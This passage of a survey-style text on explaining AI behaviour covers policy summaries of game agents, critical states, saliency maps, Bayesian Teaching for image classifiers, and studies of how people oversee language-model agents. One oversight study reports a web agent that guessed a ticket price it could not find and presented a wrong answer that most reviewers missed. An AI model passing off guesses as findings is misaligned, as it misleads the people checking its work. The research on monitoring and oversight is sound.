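Three-quarters of participants wanted both kinds of example and wanted to decide the balance themselves. Some requested examples to test their theories about a robot's priorities. This was especially useful because the system's quizzes gave no feedback, so participants could only check an answer by requesting an example.

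Many participants found the room robot the hardest to understand, although it had only 400 possible situations, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. The room robot sometimes moved backwards, and it headed for the nearest odd-numbered door. Qian and Unhelkar conclude that how familiar a robot's behaviour seems can matter as much as how complex its task is.

### Teaching a group

A robot that joins a rescue team might have to teach several people at once, some of whom learn faster than others. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) extends the closed loop to this case. Everyone sees the same demonstrations and takes the same tests, and the program keeps a particle filter for each person. It can then aim the next demonstration at the member who knows least or most, or at the team as a whole. It represents the team by either the beliefs that all members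 share or those that at least one member holds.

In a test by Jayaraman and colleagues on 300 simulated teams of three, teaching a team together took an average of 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.1 for teaching the members one after another. The teams learned about as much either way.

Whose beliefs the program aimed at made no significant difference overall. But aiming at one member worked better when all three were slow learners, and aiming at the whole team worked better when all three were fast. For mixed teams, which were the reason for the study, the differences were not significant.

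No people took part. The simulated learners updated their beliefs in almost the same way as the teacher's model assumed, which real people may not do. Each simulated learner also learned alone, whereas members of a real team could explain the robot to one another.

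## Short summaries of how a game-playing agent behaves

The programs that taught people about cars and delivery robots chose their examples using a model of the learner, but real people often didn't behave as the model predicted. A policy summary is a short set of clips or pictures that gives an overall impression of an agent's behaviour. It can be made without a model of the learner, for example by choosing clips using only the agent's own estimates of how much each decision matters.

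### Moments when the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a method of this kind for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Many such agents estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst actions:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

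For a driver, a motorway exit has high importance if missing it causes a long delay, while a turn in a city has low importance if the next one is just as good.

The program watches the agent play 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, each in a 40-step clip that ends shortly after the moment. Three invented scenes from Pac-Man show how it chooses. In scene A, a power pellet is to the left and no ghost is nearby. In scene B, a ghost is close on the left. In scene C, ghosts are on the left and above, so the only safe move is right. The last two columns give alternative measures that other researchers have used.

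| Scene | Q for left | Q for right | Q for up | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 300 | 310 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 300 | 280 | 280 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 260 | 50 | 240 | 150 | 210 |

If the summary has room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS picks B and C, both narrow escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds diversity by comparing each new scene with the most similar one already in the summary, and replacing that one only if the new scene is more important. If the agent meets A, B and C in that order, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with B and leaves C out, because C has an importance score of 240 and B has 280. The summary keeps A, so the viewer also sees what the agent does about power pellets.

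### Picking the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

One baseline showed the first few clips of play, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out, and the other showed random clips, which tend to contain common situations. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first clips, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the diverse version, was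 significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for telling apart the two weaker agents, the hardest comparison.

The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Participants often described the best agent as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more chances early in the game.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries told the middle agent from the best one more often than people who watched random clips, but they felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who have seen only a short summary don't know what is missing from it. Participants had to judge only the agents' overall skill, not predict their next moves, so the study did not measure fidelity.

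### Deciding when to take control

Sandy Huang, who had earlier chosen driving scenes with a learner model, also worked on a method without one. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max over a of Q(s, a) − average over a of Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a chosen threshold. In the Pac-Man example, a threshold of 120 would make only scene C critical.

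A person who knows the task can compare the agent's critical states with their own idea of what is dangerous. They might find that the agent takes the wrong action in a critical state, treats a harmless situation as critical, or fails to treat a dangerous one as critical. Suppose a self-driving car's critical states include pedestrians on a crossing but not pedestrians elsewhere on the road. A passenger who notices this will be ready to take over when someone steps out between parked cars.

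People found such omissions hard to use. In a study of the video game Pong, 72 participants either saw a set of critical states with at most one error or learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. A wrong action in the set sharply reduced trust. Missing or unnecessary critical states did not significantly reduce it, although people shown sets with these errors tended to take control somewhat more often. Almost half of those who saw a correct set still said they would take over in a critical situation like one they had watched the agent handle well.

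The main study had 60 participants and two policies for a simulated car. The better policy crashed once every 700 steps on average. The worse one crashed once every 640 and failed in a few simple traffic scenes that the other could handle. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, which a program had picked to differ from one another. A second group watched a minute of ordinary driving, and a third saw random states. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

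Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy (p = 0.001). They also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant. Seeing critical states therefore helped people tell a better driver from a worse one. The main analysis combined all seven critical situations, so it does not show that people intervened in the ones where the car would fail. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy, which is not clearly an improvement when both policies crash.

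### One summary for two kinds of learner

A summary chosen without a model of how the viewer learns may suit some viewers better than others. Besides their experiment with people, Lage and colleagues had two programs rebuild an agent's whole policy from a few examples. One copied what the agent had done in similar situations, and the other inferred the agent's reward function. Each program received summaries made for it and summaries made for the other.

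The imitator needs scenes varied enough that any new situation resembles one of them, while the reward learner needs choices that reveal trade-offs, such as the delivery robot's detours around mud. The reward learner can infer enough about the penalty for mud from two well-chosen detours to predict routes on a new map, but those detours help the imitator little in situations that look different. Many scattered examples may cover the common situations without ever showing the reward learner a trade-off.

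Lage and colleagues compared the programs on a grid of coloured tiles, a small version of Pac-Man and a simulator of HIV treatment. Each program generally did best with its own kind of summary. For the experiment with people, they chose summaries and test questions that preserved this pattern:

| Task | Simulated learner with its own kind of summary | Simulated learner with the other kind | People |
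|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 67–78% | 33% | 33–45% |
| Coloured grid | 78–100% | 11–22% | 37–38% |

The kind of summary made a difference to people only in the HIV task, where most of them described copying. On the grid, they did better than a simulated learner given the wrong summary but much worse than one given the right summary, so neither simulated learner was a good model of them. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may resort to copying in unfamiliar settings, which would make it risky to use one learner model for everybody.

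### Adding a map of what the agent looks at

These results were one reason Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, chose HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which makes no explicit assumption about how people reason. They tested whether it worked better with green saliency maps laid over the game.

Huber and colleagues' agents were deep neural networks that played the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. Some of these actions are interchangeable, and the agents hardly used certain ones. The estimated value of the worst action could therefore be meaningless, so they measured importance by the gap between the best and second-best actions. But this measure can understate the importance of a dangerous scene. Scene B scores only 20 because two moves are safe, although the third would be disastrous.

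The three agents had different reward functions. One learned from the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for power pellets, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. They named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better player from each pair of agents. The object score in the table adds one point for each right answer and generally subtracts one for each wrong answer.

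| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for objects | Better player chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the score for objects, with or without maps, and improved the choice of player when there were no maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve results in either task. The result closest to significance was the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062).

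People seemed to learn different things from the clips and the maps. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more likely to recognise an agent's goal, such as eating power pellets or ghosts, while those who saw maps were more likely to notice that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for written descriptions of strategy was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.088).

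Many participants ignored the green marks or found them hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with a breakdown of the different rewards the agent expects from each action. Unlike the maps, this breakdown is part of how the agent makes its decisions.

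### Are the highlights typical?

The main objection to these methods is that the most consequential moments may be rare. Each summary in Huber and colleagues' study contained about 1% of the recorded play. If all five clips show narrow escapes, a viewer may think the agent is constantly in danger, even if it spends most of its time eating pellets in empty corridors. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man. They recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so they don't give one event too much weight.

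Highlights can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave alike in the most important situations but differ greatly in overall ability. It proposes showing situations where the agents would act differently.

Small mistakes in ordinary moments add up, even though each choice has little effect on the outcome. In the example, moving right in scene A loses 50 points compared with moving left, so six such mistakes lose more points than the worst move in scene B.

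People who saw highlights were better at picking the stronger Pac-Man player and at naming what mattered to each agent than people who saw random clips, even though random clips are a fairer sample of ordinary behaviour. The studies did not test how well people could judge how often an agent does something or what it would do in a routine situation. Highlights seem most likely to distort these judgements.

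Highlights also depend on the agent's estimates being sensible. A badly trained agent may not recognise a dangerous situation, so its summary may leave it out. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

Newer methods summarise more than a few decisive moments. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers summaries made of landmarks that an agent tries to reach, and others made of the situations that most influenced its training. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write the summary from a text record of 50 complete attempts at a task, so it can describe routine behaviour as well as decisive moments. The summary for one agent that had to unlock a door correctly stated that attempts usually took 15 to 25 steps.

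People preferred these written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents from them at least as well as from the videos. Because written summaries can include patterns that the agent's behaviour does not support, Admoni and colleagues also compared them with six experts' summaries. The two sets largely agreed, and the researchers found no significant amount of invented behaviour.

Summaries can also cover teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with the paper's summaries than with a baseline, and rated the paper's summaries slightly more complete.

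### Summaries of language-model agents

Agents built on language models now carry out long tasks such as research, programming and shopping. The 28 research runs in *Atlas* (2026) averaged 84 minutes and produced or collected about 170 items each. Fourteen people reviewed them, using either an ordinary chat record or a map of the agent's steps that included the options it had postponed or rejected.

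These agents usually don't have a Q-value for every possible action, so researchers have to find the important decisions another way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a second language model judge whether the next action will strongly influence the outcome, and uses these critical states to decide when to send the agent advice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to help people. It tests how well monitoring programs find the consequential decisions in a programming agent's work, along with evidence that a user can check.

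Most of this work summarises one finished run, whereas HIGHLIGHTS summarises a policy, so the tests differ too. *AgentGUI* (2026), for example, measured how quickly and accurately eight people could find information in records of what an agent had done. Such a test does not measure whether people can predict what the agent will do next.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people could spot wrong answers from an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three 12-participant studies, one task was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

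The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three, so the comparison is rough. Many people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan while hiding a mistake in one of its steps. The list of assumptions showed choices that could have changed the answer.

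In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record of the agent's work. People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 seconds with the record alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.64 without it. The researchers had written the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still received a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

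## Choosing images that show how a classifier decides

Huber and colleagues found that well-chosen clips of a Pac-Man agent taught people more than saliency maps did. In a 2021 experiment, Yang and colleagues used a model of the learner to choose examples, then compared those examples with saliency maps for an image classifier, a program that labels photographs.

Bayesian Teaching adapts the teacher-learner equations from the rectangle game. Yang and Shafto (2017) proposed it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* as a way to explain almost any machine-learning model. The teacher searches the training data for a few examples that would lead a learner to the model's conclusion. The method goes through the equations only once, so it assumes a learner who does not consider why the teacher picked those examples.

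### Examples that lead to the classifier's answer

The classifier was ResNet-50, a neural network trained on ImageNet photographs. In one trial, the photograph shows a barn with a weathervane, which the classifier wrongly labels "flagpole". Someone who understands the classifier should predict "flagpole". To help, the teacher shows two other photographs of barns and two of flagpoles, all with their true labels. It favours sets of four that are likely to lead a learner to answer "flagpole".

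The learner here is a simulation. Like ResNet-50, it represents a photograph as a long list of numbers that describe visual features. It knows how much photographs generally vary within and between categories, but has only the four examples to show what barns and flagpoles look like. It then compares how well the new photograph fits with each pair:

P_learner(flagpole) = f(photo | flagpoles) / [f(photo | flagpoles) + f(photo | barns)].

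A simplified version uses one number per photograph, which is higher when a thin upright shape dominates the picture and averages zero across all photographs. After seeing two examples of a category, at u₁ and u₂, the learner expects other members to follow a bell curve with

mean = ψ(u₁ + u₂) / (2ψ + 1) and variance = 1 + ψ / (2ψ + 1),

where ψ is the variation between categories divided by the variation within them. If ψ is 4, flagpoles at 1 and 2 lead the learner to expect others around 1.33. This is slightly closer to zero than the average of the two, because two examples are limited evidence. Suppose the photograph of the barn has a value of 1:

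| Barns shown | Flagpoles shown | Learner's belief in "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 | 0.86 |
| 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 0.19 |

The first set leads the learner to the classifier's answer. The second leads it to "barn", because one of the barn images matches the photograph and both flagpole images show a much more obvious flagpole than the photograph does.

For a pair of categories, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled a million of the roughly 100 billion possible sets instead of looking for the single best one. The sample usually covered the full range from misleading to helpful. They counted a set as helpful if it gave the classifier's answer a probability above 0.8.

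### Choosing pixels by the same rule

The teacher can also choose parts of a photograph instead of whole photographs. It covers the picture with a random mask that lets some regions show through, then checks how likely ResNet-50 is to give the same label as before. After 1,000 masks, it averages them, giving more weight to those that led to the label:

map = Σ mᵢ · P(label | photo, mᵢ) / Σ P(label | photo, mᵢ),

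where mᵢ is the i-th mask. Suppose there are only three masks, which reveal the weathervane, the walls and the sky, and ResNet-50 answers "flagpole" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The map then gives the weathervane a weight of 0.8 and the other regions 0.1 each. The average is more useful than the best single mask when several regions would be enough. In a picture of seven goldfish, revealing any one of them could produce the label "goldfish", but the average highlights all seven.

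The saliency method RISE uses the same formula and differs only in how it generates the random masks. Bayesian Teaching therefore covers both kinds of explanation, with either photographs or pixels as the examples.

However, the simulated learner that receives photographs chooses between two categories, while the one that receives pixels is ResNet-50 itself, which chooses among 1,000. A map that helps explain a choice among 1,000 categories may not suit someone asking about a choice between two. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a dog's fur, which could help explain why a classifier labelled an image "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but not why it labelled it "dog" rather than "cat".

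### Predicting right and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues told participants that a robot classified images and sometimes made mistakes. In each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and two categories, and predicted which one the robot would choose, without feedback. In 100 trials, the classifier had misclassified the photograph, and the options were the true category and the classifier's wrong answer. In the other 50, it had been right, and the options were the true category and one that the classifier often confused with it.

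Some participants saw the names of the categories, while others saw only "Category A" and "Category B". Participants also saw helpful examples, a mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones, or none. They saw saliency maps in colour, maps that blurred the unimportant regions, or no maps. People without names or examples could only have guessed, so the researchers left out those combinations, leaving 15 of the 18 conditions. They recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 631, after excluding those who spent less than a second per trial. The two styles of map had similar effects.

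The main comparison was between people who saw only the photograph and the category names and people who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps:

| Fidelity | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to answer as they would, a habit that Yang and colleagues call belief projection. Someone who knew every true category and always projected this knowledge would predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its errors, scoring 33% overall.

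Belief projection should be strongest when the task looks easy, and the results fit this prediction. Seven raters judged whether they could match each pair of categories to the right photographs. Participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers, and worse at predicting its errors, when the raters were more familiar with the pair. Nearly everyone can tell a barn from a flagpole, so they expect the classifier to get it right too, but somebody who cannot tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier may be more likely to expect a mistake. Examples and saliency maps both weakened the effect of familiarity.

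The overall gain depends on the unusual mix of trials, which included 100 classifier errors and only 50 correct answers. With the full explanation, people predicted about 11 more of the errors and three fewer of the correct answers. If these success rates stayed the same, the explanation would lower overall fidelity for any classifier that was right more than about 64% of the time. For a classifier that was right 90% of the time, fidelity would fall from 80% to 75%. Even with the full explanation, when the classifier was wrong, people predicted the true category more often than the classifier's actual answer.

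### What the examples and the maps each contributed

The other conditions isolated the effect of each part of the explanation. The table shows how each part changed the odds of a correct prediction, after adjusting for how familiar the categories were and how accurate the classifier usually was on them. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and a figure below 1 means they fell.

| Comparison | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
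|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps or none | 0.57 | 1.54 |
| Examples or none | 0.88 (not significant) | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Helpful examples or a mixture | 2.16 | 1.06 (not significant) |

Saliency maps helped people predict the classifier's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the maps remind people that the classifier might be mistaken. A map may show the classifier relying on something irrelevant, such as the weathervane, or on something ambiguous, such as the thin metal strips that appear on both electric fans and buckles.

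The maps seem to have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at spotting errors. They reduced the odds that people would predict the true category by 43% when the classifier was right and by 35% when it was wrong. If the maps had helped people spot errors, the reduction should have been larger when the classifier was wrong.

Showing examples made no significant difference compared with showing none. Helpful examples worked better than a mixture of more and less helpful ones, but only when the classifier was right. The researchers call the mixture "random", but they spread it evenly across the range of helpfulness, so about two-fifths of the sets gave the classifier's answer a probability below 0.4. Part of the advantage of helpful examples may come from avoiding misleading ones.

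Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right. Yang and colleagues think the examples gave people a working idea of what those categories looked like. If so, people learned about the categories themselves, such as how a silky terrier differs from a Yorkshire terrier. Someone who learned this and assumed that the classifier could also tell the breeds apart would predict more of its correct answers without learning anything specific to the classifier.

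The learner model may explain why examples helped so little with the classifier's errors. The simulated learner shares ResNet-50's visual features, so a weathervane that looks like a flagpole to the classifier also looks like one to the learner, while a person just sees a barn. People in the group without explanations chose the true category more often when the classifier's answer was a category on which it was usually accurate, which supports using the classifier as a model of people. But this relationship reversed when the classifier was wrong, which is when someone checking a classifier most needs help.

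### Examples that mislead

A good learner model should identify harmful examples as well as helpful ones. This one did so in the trials where the classifier was right. The less likely the simulated learner was to reach the classifier's answer from a set of examples, the less often people predicted that answer. When the classifier was wrong, the simulated learner's conclusion was unrelated to people's predictions.

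A set of examples with true labels can therefore lead people to expect a mistake that the classifier does not make. A designer could use the simulated learner to screen out such sets, but someone who wanted to make a good classifier look unreliable could also use it to find them. The results don't suggest that the method could conceal a classifier's errors, since the choice of examples made no clear difference in cases where the classifier was wrong.

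In a separate experiment, 74 people saw a labelled photograph with two pairs of examples and judged which pair had influenced the classifier more. They chose the helpful pair 64% of the time when the other pair was misleading, and 53% of the time when it was drawn at random. Guessing would give 50%. The preference for the helpful pair was stronger for unfamiliar categories. People can evidently recognize misleading examples to some extent, but not reliably.

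### Prototypes and criticisms

Bayesian Teaching as used here explains one decision at a time. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) instead set out to summarise a whole dataset. They argued that prototypes are not enough, because people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, adds criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. For dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and dogs in costumes.

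The method measures how well the prototypes represent pictures like x:

gap(x) = average similarity of x to all the pictures − average similarity of x to the prototypes.

The method first picks the prototypes that together best match the collection. It then picks as criticisms the pictures whose gap is furthest from zero, with a preference for variety. The gap is a picture's average similarity to the collection minus its average similarity to the prototypes. Suppose a collection has four pictures of dogs sitting, four of dogs running and two of dogs in costumes, and that similarity is 1 for two pictures of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best two prototypes are one sitting dog and one running dog. The gap is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for each sitting or running dog and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for each dog in a costume, so a dog in a costume becomes the first criticism.

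In a pilot study, participants saw six groups of related animals, such as different kinds of fox, and had to place a new photograph in the right group.

| Pictures shown for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random pictures | 55% | 1.31 |
| About 100 pictures per species | 56% | 1.86 |

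A few chosen pictures worked better than a hundred, but the study had only four participants. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, listed the small number of participants among its open questions. The groups were also real kinds of animal, so the test measured what people had learned about the world rather than whether they could predict a classifier's mistakes.

In another 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues described MMD-critic as a form of teaching in which a learner tries to reconstruct the whole collection from the pictures it receives. But typical pictures may not be the best for teaching. In earlier work that Yang and Shafto describe, a program sorted images into its own categories, and people who saw examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching recognised these categories better than people who saw the most typical examples.

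### Tests against other kinds of explanation

Studies of explanations can easily reveal the model's output to participants by accident. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME's feature weights, for example, come with a predicted probability that usually gives the output away. They designed two tests to avoid this. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples of a model's decisions, predicted its decisions on new cases, studied the same examples with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw one decision and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one.

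The models were right in half the cases, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to predict from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates gave more than 2,100 answers. The table shows the change in fidelity, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations:

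| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (feature weights) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually guarantees the decision) | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Most similar prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps across the decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the improvement with prototypes in the counterfactual test was statistically significant (p = 0.032). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by task instead, the only significant change was an 11-point gain with LIME on the income records (p = 0.014). Across 20 such comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance. Prototypes and LIME also explained different models, because the prototype method is itself a classifier that gives each input the label of its closest prototype.

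Prototypes may have failed in the forward test because people had to remember 16 examples, which some found difficult. In the counterfactual test, the prototype was shown next to the case in question. The model classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other small changes. The prototype was another review that balanced criticism with mild praise, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. The altered version still contained both words, which correctly suggested that the decision would not change.

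People's ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly. The combination of all four methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly help people answer correctly. Later work on text also found some benefit from prototypes. In *Proto-lm* (2023), people who saw them predicted a language model's classifications better than a random baseline.

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied Bayesian Teaching to a classifier that looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the method searched 10,000 sets of four examples. Each set contained one correct and one incorrect diagnosis of pneumothorax, and one correct and one incorrect all-clear. The method chose a set that would lead a copy of the classifier's final decision stage, trained on those four examples alone, to the same diagnosis as the original.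 Seven radiology residents and a medical student then predicted the classifier's diagnoses and got an average of six out of eight right.

The classifier was wrong in half of the eight cases, so the participants could not have done this well just by knowing the true diagnosis. But there was no comparison group without explanations. Participants also saw the classifier's saliency map of each X-ray before they predicted the classifier's diagnosis. The map showed the probability of pneumothorax that the classifier assigned to each point. The classifier made its diagnosis from those same probabilities, so participants may have got much of the answer from the map.

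In a second task, participants decided whether they would certify the classifier for similar images. Sometimes they saw examples and a map, and sometimes only a map. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong. Adding the examples made no reliable difference. Their decisions depended mainly on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, as belief projection would suggest.

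One way to limit belief projection is to hide the right answer from people. In *AtomEx* (2026), participants predicted whether an image classifier would answer yes or no without being told which category it detected. They studied six solved examples and a scorecard, a simple surrogate that gives points to parts of an image. On the scorecard for a beagle detector, parts marked in red were worth five points and parts in each of four other colours were worth two. A yes needed six points, so red and one other colour were enough, as were three colours without red. Participants might still have guessed the category from the solved examples.

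### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, which is one reason to simulate the learner. Bayesian Teaching used a simulated learner to choose its examples. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could replace human participants in studies comparing kinds of explanation. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies and checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

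Their measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The averages across the 14 models were:

| What people did in the original study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learned to predict who was over the alcohol limit | 0.71 |
| Predicted people's incomes, with or without an AI's advice | 0.67 |
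| Edited training data to improve a model | 0.57 |
| Rated plans for getting a loan after a refusal | 0.51 |
| All five | 0.65 |

GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation with people, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest, at 0.31. Newer or larger models were not always better. In the study about improving a model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both had a correlation of −0.5.

The income study is the most directly relevant to examples and saliency maps. People had done best with an AI's advice and two similar cases from its training data, worse with no advice, and worst with advice and feature weights. Only four of the 14 models reproduced this order. Nine had a correlation of 0.5 with it, which with three conditions means they swapped two neighbouring places. A random order would do at least this well half the time, so a single result of this kind is weak evidence.

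Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong. Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the amount by which the model's score differs from it. The model keeps two explanations i and j in the right order whenever

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

In the alcohol study, people who saw how small changes would alter the outcome got 63.6% of answers right, compared with 59.0% for those who saw no explanation. A model might score 20 points higher than people without an explanation and 17 points higher with one. It would still rank the explanation first, because the three-point difference between its errors is smaller than the 4.6-point difference between people's scores. If it scored only 15 points higher than people with the explanation, it would reverse the order. The method is therefore most reliable when explanations differ greatly in their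 effects on people, but researchers rarely know in advance whether they do.

Some of the disagreement may come from changes to the tasks. The formula for blood alcohol is well known, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule that the models could not have memorised. They also had to reconstruct materials for several studies. In a second version of the income study, the models guessed professions from biographies. They did so well without explanations that explanations could help little, and the researchers left this version out of the main results.

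About 100 responses were usually enough to stabilize a model's ranking, but if that ranking differed from people's, more responses would not bring it closer. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to complement tests with people, not to replace them. None of the five original studies measured fidelity, so it is unknown whether the models' predictions of a classifier's answers would be biased toward their own answers, as people's are.

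## Teaching people when an AI adviser can be relied on

Someone who consults an AI adviser needs to know whether its answer is more likely to be right than their own. That depends on the person as well as the model, since a beginner may gain from advice that an expert should ignore. The person doesn't need to predict the model's exact answer, which participants in the image-classifier experiments had to do.

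Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a short course that people take before working with an AI to learn when they can rely on it. Researchers call such a course onboarding.

### A learner who remembers similar cases

The learner model starts with a rule of thumb people already have, such as "let the AI answer whenever I am unsure". Each example in the course overrides this rule for cases that seem similar enough. A remembered example zᵢ counts towards the decision on a new case z only if their similarity, K(z, zᵢ), is greater than γᵢ, a limit the learner sets for that example. The learner adds up the similarities of the counted examples that favoured the AI, does the same for those that favoured answering alone, and follows the larger total. If no example counts, the learner goes back to the rule of thumb.

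The teacher is a program whose input is a collection of cases, along with whether the person or the AI does better on each. It adds one example at a time, choosing the example and the limit that would most reduce the mistakes the person and the AI make as a team. In one version, the same decision must be best for every case within the limit. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this version achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of examples of the same size, if the learner behaves as modelled.

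Suppose there are nine questions, three each about plants, musicians and politics. The AI is always wrong about plants and always right about the other topics. The person has a 40% chance of answering correctly about plants or musicians and a 70% chance about politics, and lets the AI answer whenever their own chance is below 50%. The table shows how many right answers to expect after different lessons.

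| Example taught | Plants | Musicians | Politics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| A plant question: answer it yourself | 1.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| A politics question: let the AI answer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6.0 |
| A musician question: let the AI answer | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| The plant question, which the learner also applies to musicians | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The teacher picks the plant question first because it corrects the most serious mistake, then the politics question, which brings the total to 7.2. The musician question is useless because the rule of thumb already works there. In the last row, a learner who generalises too far and decides that the AI is also bad at musician questions does worse than someone who had no lesson.

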